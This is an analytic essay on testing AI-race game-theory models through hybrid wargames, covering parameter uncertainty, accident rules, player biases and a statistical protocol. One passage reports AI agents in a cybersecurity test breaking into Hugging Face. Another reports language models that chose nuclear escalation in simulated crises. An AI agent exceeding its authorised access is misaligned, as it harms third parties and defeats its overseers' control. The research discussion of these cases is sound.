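Sytsma tested the policy on simulated races in which the leader's income would otherwise reach 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The follower acted once the leader had five times its income. The policy prevented the hundredfold gap in only 6 percent of runs when λₓ was positive, which made a technology lead self-reinforcing. It succeeded in 68 percent of runs with a negative λₓ, though there were only about 80 of these. Two groups of players could choose the same policy at the same moment and reach opposite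 conclusions about it because λₓ, which they never saw, was positive in one game and negative in the other.

The model also assumes that people can deploy AGI reliably, and it leaves out misuse and loss of control, so no run can end in disaster. To include these dangers in the game, designers would have to add an accident function, such as the Armstrong rule, and decide how to convert a gap in logarithms into a lead that a team can use for safety.

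**A choice to accelerate.** The model by Abraham and colleagues would make the game much simpler to run. Each country chooses baseline or accelerated development. Whoever gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the cautious one has a probability x of being first, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, c, when AGI arrives. Accelerating against a cautious rival pays when

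(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the left side is 2. If c is 1, two cautious countries expect 6 each. One that accelerates alone expects 7 and leaves its rival with 3, while two that accelerate expect 5 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would prefer mutual caution. If c is 3, a country that accelerates alone expects 5 instead of 6, so mutual caution is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that slows down alone drops from 3 to 1.

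Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with a fixed probability, p, and the countries receive interim returns from their existing AI. With p = 0.8, AGI takes five rounds on average, and a four-turn game would end without it 41 percent of the time. Interim returns can make caution stable even in the prisoner's dilemma. For this to happen when countries stick to one strategy until AGI arrives, a cautious country's interim return must exceed a lone accelerator's by more than 0.25 a round when p is 0.8, or by more than 1 when p is 0.5. The game's designers would set these returns, so they could create or remove the dilemma with the same players.

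This model would leave out much of the worked game. It treats the two countries as identical, so Team 1's two extra units of compute would give it no advantage, and past research would not bring AGI any closer. The cost is also the same whether one country accelerates or both do, though Abraham and colleagues list changing this as a possible extension. The model has no random accident either. A designer could add one by replacing a guaranteed cost of 1 with a 10 percent chance of losing 10. The average loss would be the same, but players who fear large losses might behave very differently.

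### How uncertain the growth figures are

Designers could replace the invented growth rule with published figures, but these vary too widely to determine who wins. Sytsma's range for λₓ, the rate at which a technology gap grows or shrinks by itself, runs from −0.30 to 0.50 a year. Suppose the leader's technology is 11 percent better than the follower's, which matches Team 2's capability lead over Team 1 when r is 0.5. If nothing else affected the gap for four years, the advantage would shrink to 3 percent at the bottom of the range, while at the top the leader's technology would become more than twice as good as the follower's.

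The two ends of the range rest on different kinds of evidence. The lower end draws on studies of how quickly research loses its value, which usually assume about 15 percent a year. The upper end represents AI that improves itself, for which there is no historical precedent. Sytsma starts from an estimate that better software doubles the effective value of compute every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in logarithms. Automated research then multiplies the speed by four. Sytsma further assumes that half of software progress matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting gap between the rivals:

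0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 = 0.53

Sytsma rounds this down to 0.5. The estimate behind the fourfold speed-up ranges from threefold to sixfold, which would give 0.35 to 0.88 with the other assumptions unchanged. If half of the speed-up lasted instead of a quarter, the original result would double to 1.05. Several of the other parameters are even less certain. For β and ρ, the effects of deployment and technology on each other, Sytsma uses the full range from 0 to 1 because no evidence exists to narrow it.

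As with RAND's automated wargames, the share of runs that end a certain way is not the probability of that outcome, because it depends on the range of values tried. In Sytsma's simulations, around four-fifths of the runs led to a widening gap, but the program drew λₓ evenly from a range in which about five-eighths of the values were positive. In the worked game, Team 2 would win 65 percent of the runs if an analyst tried every value of r between 0 and 1 equally often, but only 32 percent if the range went up to 2.

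Even more strangely, compute growth can lower the predicted risk. Suppose a turn lasts six months, the doubling time in Gan's baseline, and both teams in the worked game use all their compute for research. Without growth, they finish at 0.80 and 0.64, with a predicted risk of 68 percent. With compute doubling every turn, they finish at 3.0 and 2.4. The lead of 0.6 now exceeds the enmity of 0.5, so the leader chooses complete safety and the predicted risk is zero.

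This result follows from measuring capability as total compute, so it isn't evidence that faster growth makes AI safe. Team 1 has 25 percent more compute than Team 2 in every turn, with or without growth, but the difference between their totals keeps rising. If capability depended on the logarithm of total compute instead, the lead would stay the same however fast both teams grew. Even with better data on chip production, the designers would still have to decide how compute translates into a lead that a team can give up for safety.

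### Accidents before the end of the race

In both the Armstrong model and the one by Abraham and colleagues, the danger comes at the end of the race, but accidents can also happen during development. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The incident was far less severe than the disaster in the Armstrong model, which leaves every team with a payoff of 0, but the worked game has no rule that could produce such an incident in its second turn.

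The omission affects how people would play, because teams choose their safety levels only after all the research is done and so have no reason to be careful in the first four turns. If designers added a 5 percent chance of a serious accident in each turn, the chance of at least one in the whole game would be about 19 percent. Designers would then have to decide whether teams could reduce this risk and how much research they would have to give up to do so, since a fixed 5 percent would add suspense but give teams no reason to take precautions.

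Some race models, including those by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh, spread the danger over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also includes a hazard that developers share, and calculates how it affects racing over a period of rapid AI progress. The last version of the game in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* adds risks that accumulate, which could give the United States and China a reason to cooperate. In a game built on such a model, a team's safety decision in the first turn could affect whether the game reaches a second turn.

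Smaller accidents need their own rule because they may change the race without ending it. Abraham and colleagues suggest that a minor accident could cause a public backlash that slows AI development. Suppose r is 0.5 and an accident in the second turn forces Team 2 to stop research for that turn. Team 2 loses 0.160 and finishes with 0.480, so Team 1 wins with 0.577. The predicted risk of a final disaster falls from 87 to 81 percent, but only because Team 1's lead is larger than Team 2's would have been. The equations do not account for learning from the accident. If it frightened the players into being more careful, the effect would appear only in the safety levels they chose after the fourth turn.

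## What play can and cannot test in a model

The table compares the games by what rules or programs worked out, what people decided, whether evidence from outside the game supported the core model, and how often the game was repeated.

| Game | What rules or programs computed | What people decided | Outside support for the core | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-Nation Simulation | Growth, armed strength, leaders' chance of staying in office | Spending, trade, alliances, diplomacy | Mixed results against data on real countries | Yes, in several series |
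| RAND Strategy Assessment Center | Combat, and the choices of any side without a human team | Which war plan to follow | Little, since no superpower war had happened | Yes, mostly with programs as players |
| World Climate | Carbon in the air and warming | Pledges to cut emissions | Strong: measurements since 1850 and larger models | Many sessions |
| Global 21 | The search for some of the ships | Orders and tactics | Partial: navies can test sensors in peacetime | One nine-day game |
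| Intelligence Rising | Research rolls and a few scores | Research, policy, negotiation | None for the odds that advanced AI is safe | 43 games, with varying rulings |
| AI Futures exercise | Unclear, apart from shares of compute in one game | Actions of governments, companies and AIs | Unknown, since the rules are unpublished | More than 30 |
| Infinite Potential | Nothing, because RAND scripts events | Recommendations to the government | Not applicable | 52 exercises, nine scenarios |
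| Worked race game | Capability, the winner and whether disaster follows | Use of compute, level of safety | None for the invented growth rule | None, as it is only an example |

World Climate has the best-supported core, but it has no theory of how negotiators will behave, so nothing they do can count against it. The worked race game, by contrast, has a formula that gives an exact level of safety for the leading team, but its growth rule has no support. Brody's nuclear experiment with the Inter-Nation Simulation came closest to a proper test, because he had both hypotheses about alliances and hostility and data from a set of runs.

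### Predictions about behaviour can fail

People in a hybrid game can act differently from what a formal model predicts. In the worked game, a team that leads by 0.063 should choose a safety level of about 0.13. If leading teams kept choosing 0.6, the theory would be wrong about those teams. They might value the outcomes differently than their briefing sheet specifies, trust their rival to hold back, or fail to see how easily the rival could overtake them.

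The choices alone can't show which explanation is right, so the organisers need to ask the players promptly. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a guide to how military games go wrong, cites an estimate that 90 percent of a game's data is in the players' heads and disappears unless someone collects it immediately. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) adds that the players' reasoning matters most when a game runs only once or twice.

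Some of what happens in a game is real. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) discusses games in which officers at separate posts command simulated forces over a network. The officers really do send orders and misunderstand each other. Rubel, who then chaired the Naval War College's wargaming department, argues that researchers can treat this behaviour like experimental data but must treat the output of the underlying simulation differently. Similarly, teams in a race game really do make promises and suspect each other, even though the AI disaster is simulated.

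One objection is that players are not heads of state. Weuve and colleagues think a former ambassador could reasonably play a president, but a junior naval officer probably could not. People playing roles far above their experience tend to focus on details they know from their own jobs.

Whether it matters that the players are students and not government leaders depends on what the theory claims. The Armstrong model covers any two actors with the payoffs and information it specifies. If students understand the rules, accept the payoffs and still behave differently than the model predicts, their behavior is a counterexample to that general claim. Restricting the model to experienced governments would make it a narrower theory, and would require an explanation of what experience changes in the equations. The students' choices would still be a poor forecast of what the American or Chinese government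 would do.

Low stakes are a more serious problem. Rubel observes that players are usually more aggressive than real commanders. In a game, nobody dies, no subordinates protest at being put in danger, and players have no future to protect after the last move. In Cold War games, American teams often lost their amphibious groups because they had left them in exposed positions.

In a race game, this bias would push teams towards low safety, as the Armstrong model also predicts for a close race. Low safety in play would therefore be weak evidence for the model, but unexpected caution would be good evidence against it. Organisers could bring players' goals closer to those the model assumes by paying them according to its payoffs, though losing a small prize would still be very different from losing a country.

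Low stakes can make players reckless, but comparing two versions of the same game partly avoids this problem. If players can see their rival's capability in only one version, and low stakes increase recklessness equally in both, the difference in play can still show the effect of that information. The comparison fails if the stakes are so low that nearly everyone races in both versions, because little difference can then appear.

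### Moves the model has no variable for

Players can also find actions that a model leaves out, as they did in Davis's Korean game. Hanley (2017), in *Changing DoD’s Analysis Paradigm*, calls this problem structural indeterminacy, meaning that the analyst does not know which elements belong in the model or how they are related. Running the program again doesn't help, because every run contains the same elements. Hanley quotes Thomas Schelling's comparison with an artist who hides a face in a drawing and can't judge how hard it is to see without showing the picture to somebody else.

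A Japanese naval game from 1942 shows how valuable such a discovery can be and how easily an organisation can waste it. Before the battle, the staff of the Combined Fleet played through their plan to attack Midway. According to Rubel, someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers during the raid. The plan depended on surprise, and the planners seem to have ignored the question. They did not even add searches in the area where American ships might be waiting, and American carriers then ambushed the Japanese force.

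Historians more often mention another moment in that game, when the umpires restored a Japanese carrier that American bombers had sunk. Rubel defends the ruling because the hit came from a very unlikely dice roll for bombers in level flight, which had rarely hit ships. The game was useful for the question it raised about an ambush, not for the number of carriers sunk.

A new move may be impossible or unimportant. Weuve and colleagues describe umpires who let forces do things nobody had shown to be feasible, such as assembling a marine brigade with its equipment at sea. A team in a race game might likewise announce that it has stolen a rival's model and caught up overnight. The move reveals a gap in the equations, but experts in computer security and AI development would have to work out whether such a theft could erase the rival's lead.

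If 20 groups propose nothing new, the inference that the model is complete is weaker still, because the game may have discouraged them from looking. Weuve and colleagues warn that players and controllers are drawn towards whatever the models handle well. If the order form has boxes only for research and building compute, few teams will propose mutual inspections. Adding a blank space for other actions would be an easy improvement.

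Hanley gives nine historical examples of games played before wars and campaigns, and reports that almost all of them correctly identified factors that drove success. He also describes a February 1990 game about an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait, played six months before the real invasion. The game wrongly had Iraqi forces advance into Saudi Arabia, but it correctly showed the need for an unusual coalition, the difficulty of transporting forces and the shortage of precision weapons. Many senior officials who heard about it in March were not interested. Hanley does not count the games that identified the wrong factors, so his examples don't give a success rate.

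### Assumed equations always pass

Play cannot confirm an assumed equation, because the game is built to obey it. If the leader in the worked game chooses a safety level of 0.13 in each of 100 runs, about 87 runs will end in disaster. This result confirms that the random number generator works, but any other accident function that gave 87 percent at that level would have produced the same result, whatever the real danger.

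Repeating a game can make a biased result look stronger. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, compare the bias of a language model used as a player to a butcher's thumb on a scale. Weighing the same steak a hundred times gives a very precise wrong answer. An error in the core model also persists however many times the game is run.

Rubel describes a military organisation that combined the results of many games and gave more weight to those that recurred. Its system mostly recorded the opinions of senior experts, and the same experts often came to several games, so their views gained weight each time. He also gives a contrived example of two games in which several ships of one type sink. The umpires carefully assess the ships' defences in one game, but in the other they sink some ships on purpose to see how headquarters handles the reports. Anyone who only counted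 the losses would conclude that that type of ship was vulnerable.

A later version of RAND's automated system provides an apparent counterexample. In an essay printed with *Wargame Pathologies*, Rubel recalls a large game for students from several war colleges in which the system assessed the results. American air commanders kept complaining about their aircraft's poor performance. After a long search, the staff found that the program gave tactical aircraft only 25 percent effectiveness at night. The rule dated from before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles, and had stayed unchanged through years of updates to the rest of the program.

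Play led people to reject an assumed rule here, but the evidence against it came from the officers' knowledge of real aircraft. The game only gave them a reason to examine the rule, which would have been just as wrong if nobody had complained. Players of an AI race game can sometimes spot a wrong rule from their own knowledge too. For example, an engineer at an AI company may know that doubling the number of chips does not double the speed of research. But no player has lived through the arrival of an AI that transforms the world, so nobody can recognise a wrong accident function the way the air commanders recognised a wrong figure for night operations.

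An absurd result can also show that an equation is faulty, as when doubling compute every turn in the worked game produced zero risk. Players might notice the fault first, but a designer could have found it by running the program without them.

Support for an equation has to come from measurements outside the game, and even these can mislead. In an analysis Hanley quotes, controlled tests at sea suggested that a ship with the American Aegis system and some short-range defences would stop at least 90 percent of incoming missiles. In actual battles, ships of other navies had stopped about 75 percent, all of them with short-range weapons or methods such as decoys. Of more than 220 missiles fired at ships since 1967, only one had been shot down by a surface-to-air missile. Playing a wargame that used the 90 percent figure would not have revealed this discrepancy, because the game would have kept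 reproducing the figure it was given.

### Numbers that look like findings

Sceptics worry more about games that seem to succeed than about games that fail. Rubel writes that games can produce "valid-looking garbage", and gives an example from the Naval War College's Global game of 2000. Under pressure from the game's directors, the small control cell playing the American national leadership made quick, aggressive decisions, which let the commanders below it strike first and win a crushing victory. The official judgement was that fast, networked command was a very good thing. Rubel, who watched the game, considers that judgement invalid because the political decisions were so unrealistic.

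A computer can make the problem worse. Hanley calls both wargames and combat simulations pseudoexperiments, experiments on a model instead of the world. He quotes a warning that simulations look so realistic that observers often forget they are not watching nature, "a disastrous error". He also notes that many people doubt predictions about human behaviour from games but readily accept predictions from computer models. In an AI race game, this would mean doubting the players' choices, even though real people made them, while trusting the computer's accident figure.

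The errors in a model's inputs also add up. Hanley gives a rule of thumb from American analysts in the Second World War, who estimated the error in a result by multiplying the typical error of one input by the square root of the number of inputs. With 5,000 inputs and an error of 10 percent in each, the result could be wrong by a factor of seven. The analysts therefore did not recommend a change unless they expected roughly a threefold improvement. With 16 inputs, the same rule gives an error of 40 percent. This favours small models, though the inputs of a race model are uncertain by much more than 10 percent.

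Players may also learn to exploit quirks in the model instead of outplaying the opponent. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer who played NAVTAG, a computer game the US Navy once used for training. The program normally ran in two-minute turns but switched to 30-second turns when missiles were approaching. The officer kept his radars off to avoid revealing his position until he saw the turns get shorter. He then switched the radars on and fired at the missiles, and an analyst who saw only his moves might have mistaken this for good tactical timing.

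Players of a race game would look for similar clues. If they discovered that compute built in the last turn is worthless, they would all stop building it then, and a report might mistake this for a sudden loss of interest in long-term investment. Strict rules can also distract players who aren't exploiting them. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, warns that players in rigid teaching games can focus on the rules at the expense of learning.

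Defenders of hybrid games reply that people can inspect, vary and reject an explicit equation, which they can't easily do with a facilitator's judgement. Rubel's account gives them some support. When good, fixed rules determine the results, analysts can work backwards from an outcome to the decisions behind it. In freely adjudicated games, the umpires sometimes choose the situation that the sponsor needs for the next move and then invent battle results that lead to it. Such a game can reveal defects in a plan, but Rubel rules out using it to find out who would win.

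Hanley agrees that models add objectivity and rigour to a game, as long as participants can question them and umpires can explain them. Many large simulations don't meet these conditions. He compares RAND's system, which was open to review, to an engineering library where anyone could look up a subject but only the developers understood the whole. Weuve and colleagues warn that players may refuse to believe an opaque model's results and that controllers may believe them too readily.

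The defenders' argument is therefore strongest when the core model fits on a page. A sceptic who dislikes the Armstrong model's accident rule can write another and recalculate every ending in an afternoon. Professional designers often prefer simple tools. A game designer on a podcast by IDA, a research institute that works for the US government, calls dice the best tool for a wargame and says that big models are sometimes useful for adding events to the game or for analysis afterwards.

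Some wargamers reject the demand for quantitative rigour. An article in War on the Rocks likens dismissing a wargame for not being driven by data to criticising a historian for not using regression analysis. The comparison is fair when experts play a single game to explore a problem, but less fair once a game displays an 87 percent risk of disaster, because the designers have made a quantitative claim and should be able to defend it.

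### The 2026 debate over analytic wargames

In 2026 the argument turned to whether language models can play analytic wargames, which researchers run several times to test a question. Panda and Reddie, writing about nuclear crises, argue that wargames are for studying human judgement under pressure, and that games played entirely by language models show only how language models behave. JAPCC (2026), a NATO centre for air power, similarly says that the distinctive value of wargaming is the data it provides on how participants perceive, choose and adapt.

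Panda and Reddie were responding to an experiment by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who matched language models against each other in simulated nuclear crises. At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Panda and Reddie suspect that the models' training data contained too much about threats and resolve and too little about ending wars.

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tried a crisis game of their own. Their language models avoided war when the models could set their own goals, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the crisis escalated to nuclear war. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They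 say they can't tell which difference mattered.

Human players in an AI race game may also behave very differently if they are told to win the race than if they are told to protect their country, even if the equations are identical. If two versions of an experiment have different briefing sheets, the wording may cause a difference in behavior that the designers wrongly attribute to the model.

League and Dawson find that most games described as analytic have not properly measured statistical significance, adequately dealt with bias or included enough control games. They want to treat wargames as scientific experiments and use language models to run them many times. They also argue that Panda and Reddie's definition is too narrow, because teams of people and AI systems may make future strategic decisions.

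That may well be true of an AI race, whose participants will have the best AI advisers available. But language models can't replace people in a test of what people do. In Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game, apparently because the models were reproducing history from their training data. A language model trained on accounts of AI races might reproduce those too. A better use would be to have language models play a race game many times before people do, to find loopholes like the one in NAVTAG.

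### A protocol for testing a race model

A fair test would start with written predictions and a statement of which results would count against them. Weuve and colleagues complain about reports that simply declare that a game validated a concept, which is harder to do when the predictions were written in advance.

The Armstrong model yields an unusually testable prediction about how knowing a rival's capability affects safety. To test it, designers could drop the compute turns, set enmity at 0.5, and draw each team's capability at random between 0 and 1, as in the original model. Half of the pairs, chosen at random, would learn both capabilities. In the other half, each team would learn only its own and would know that its rival's is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The table gives the predicted safety for a leader with a capability of 0.64.

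| Rival's capability | Lead | Leader's safety if capabilities are known | Leader's safety if each team knows only its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| 0.14 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

Secrecy should make the leader more careful in the close race and less careful in the one-sided race. The effect reverses when the lead is a third of the leader's capability. If both teams choose at the same moment, the theory also allows lower safety when capabilities are known, down to 0.06 in the close race and 0.50 in the one-sided race, but the first is still below 0.43 and the second above it. If uncertainty simply made people cautious, secrecy would increase safety in both races, so the experiment could distinguish the model from this common-sense view.

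The designers should repeat the test with a different core. Fudenberg and Koh's model is a good choice because secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in it, although a game built on it would need several turns. If secrecy made teams more reckless with both cores, even in close races, the Armstrong prediction would be in serious doubt. If it made them more careful with one core and less careful with the other, each theory might be right about its own kind of race, and the designers would still need to ask which kind the real AI race resembles.

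The white cell should log every override, including what the core computed, what the white cell changed and why. Weuve and colleagues list undocumented rulings among the causes of bad analysis. An analyst can use the log to find out whether the result depended on a ruling, as it did in the worked game when the timing of a theft changed the winner. The designers should also decide before play whether runs with overrides will count in the test.

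Finally, some groups should play a control game with the same roles, briefing and number of turns, but with a facilitator deciding the results instead of a formal model. If these teams race just as often, the model's equations did not cause the racing.

The control game would also help to measure persuasion. Researchers could ask everyone, before and after play, how likely a disaster would be in a real AI race. They could randomly assign the other groups to two versions of the worked game, one in which each unit of research adds 0.02 to capability (a predicted risk of 87 percent) and one in which it adds 0.1 (37 percent). If players of the first version left with higher estimates for the real world than players of the second, the game would have made an assumption more persuasive without testing it, and the researchers should explain this to the players.

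### How many runs a test needs

Suppose that teams race in half of the runs when capabilities are hidden and in 80 percent when they are known. With five runs of each version, there is about a one-in-four chance that the second version will show no more racing than the first. The usual formula for the number of runs in each condition is

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² / (p − q)²

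Here p and q are the two racing rates and m is their average. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent when there is no real difference, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of the stated size. For rates of 0.5 and 0.8, the formula gives 38.5, which rounds up to 39 runs per condition, or 78 in all.

| Racing rates to tell apart | Runs per condition |
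|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 20 |
| 50% and 80% | 39 |
| 50% and 70% | 93 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 |

The full protocol has six conditions, because capabilities can be known or hidden in the control game and under each of the two cores. To detect a difference between 50 and 80 percent in each of the three comparisons, researchers would need 234 runs, or 1,872 players with two teams of four in each run. By comparison, Intelligence Rising's organisers took almost four years to run 43 games.

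Testing the prediction about close races takes even more runs. If capabilities are random, only a third of the draws produce a close race, in which the lead is less than a third of the leader's capability. The designers can't quietly discard the other draws, because that would make the briefing false. They would need about 117 runs per condition to get 39 close races, although the other runs would help test the prediction about one-sided races.

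Having each group play several runs reduces the number of groups needed, but less than proportionally. If each group plays three runs of one version and its results are correlated at 0.5, the researchers need twice as many runs for the same precision, or 78 runs per condition from 26 groups instead of 39 runs from 39 groups. Recording the exact safety level instead of only whether a team raced would usually reduce the number of runs needed.

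No organiser could recruit enough senior officials for such an experiment. Members of the public could play a short version online, alone instead of in teams. That would be enough to test a claim that applies to anyone with the model's payoffs. Officials are more useful in a few long games with open-ended moves, where a single group can find something the model omits and the organiser doesn't need enough games to calculate a percentage.

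### Replaying recorded strategies

An analyst can learn more from each game through exploratory modelling, which means holding the teams' recorded decisions fixed and recomputing the results under many other assumptions. Twenty values for the return on building compute, 10 for the productivity of research and 10 accident rules make 2,000 combinations. Applying them to 39 recorded games gives 78,000 results, which a laptop could produce quickly because the equations are simple.

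An assumption can sometimes be changed after play and the result recalculated without running the game again. In the worked game, the accident draw comes after the last decision. Suppose a winning team chose a safety level, s, of 0.4. Its risk of disaster is 60 percent if the probability is 1 − s, but 36 percent if it is (1 − s)². If the players did not know the rule when they chose, they would have made the same decisions under either one, so the recalculated risk is exactly what the game would have given. If they did know the rule, they might have taken less care under the second one because it makes disaster less likely.

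Replay fails when a changed assumption would have changed what the players saw before they acted. Hanley similarly criticizes combat simulations in which analysts improve one weapon and leave everything else alone, because the analysts assume that commanders would not change their plans in response.

Suppose two teams play the worked game with a return on building, r, of 0.5, and divide their compute as in the earlier example, where only Team 1 builds. Team 2 ends with the higher capability, chooses a safety level of 0.12 and wins, while Team 1 chooses 0.08. If an analyst replays these decisions with r at 0.8, Team 1 has the higher capability, wins with its recorded safety level of 0.08 and faces a 92 percent risk of disaster.

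Real players would probably have departed from the replay. Going into the fourth turn, Team 1 would have had 27 units of compute instead of 20 and been only 0.04 behind, so it might well have put everything into research. It would then have finished ahead, 0.985 to 0.640, and the formula would have let it choose a safety level of 0.69, with a risk of 31 percent. In that case, the replay is wrong by a factor of three because it makes Team 1 act as though it were still losing.

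Analysts can reduce the problem by asking teams for conditional plans, such as "if our rival has three times our compute, we will offer a treaty". The computer can then follow a different branch of the plan when the assumptions change, much as it did with RAND's analytic war plans. But a conditional plan is a team's forecast of its own behaviour, and people may be wrong about what they would do in a situation they have never faced.

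A safer method is to use replay to decide which games to play next. In the example, the winner changes when r is about 0.56. Team 1's capability is still slightly lower at that point, but its lower safety level makes up the difference. Below 0.56, Team 2 still wins with the recorded strategies, although Team 1 might have acted differently if it had seen another result. Above 0.56, Team 1 wins the replay with a safety level it chose when it was behind. New groups could play the game with r set to 0.6, and the analyst could compare their decisions with the recorded ones.
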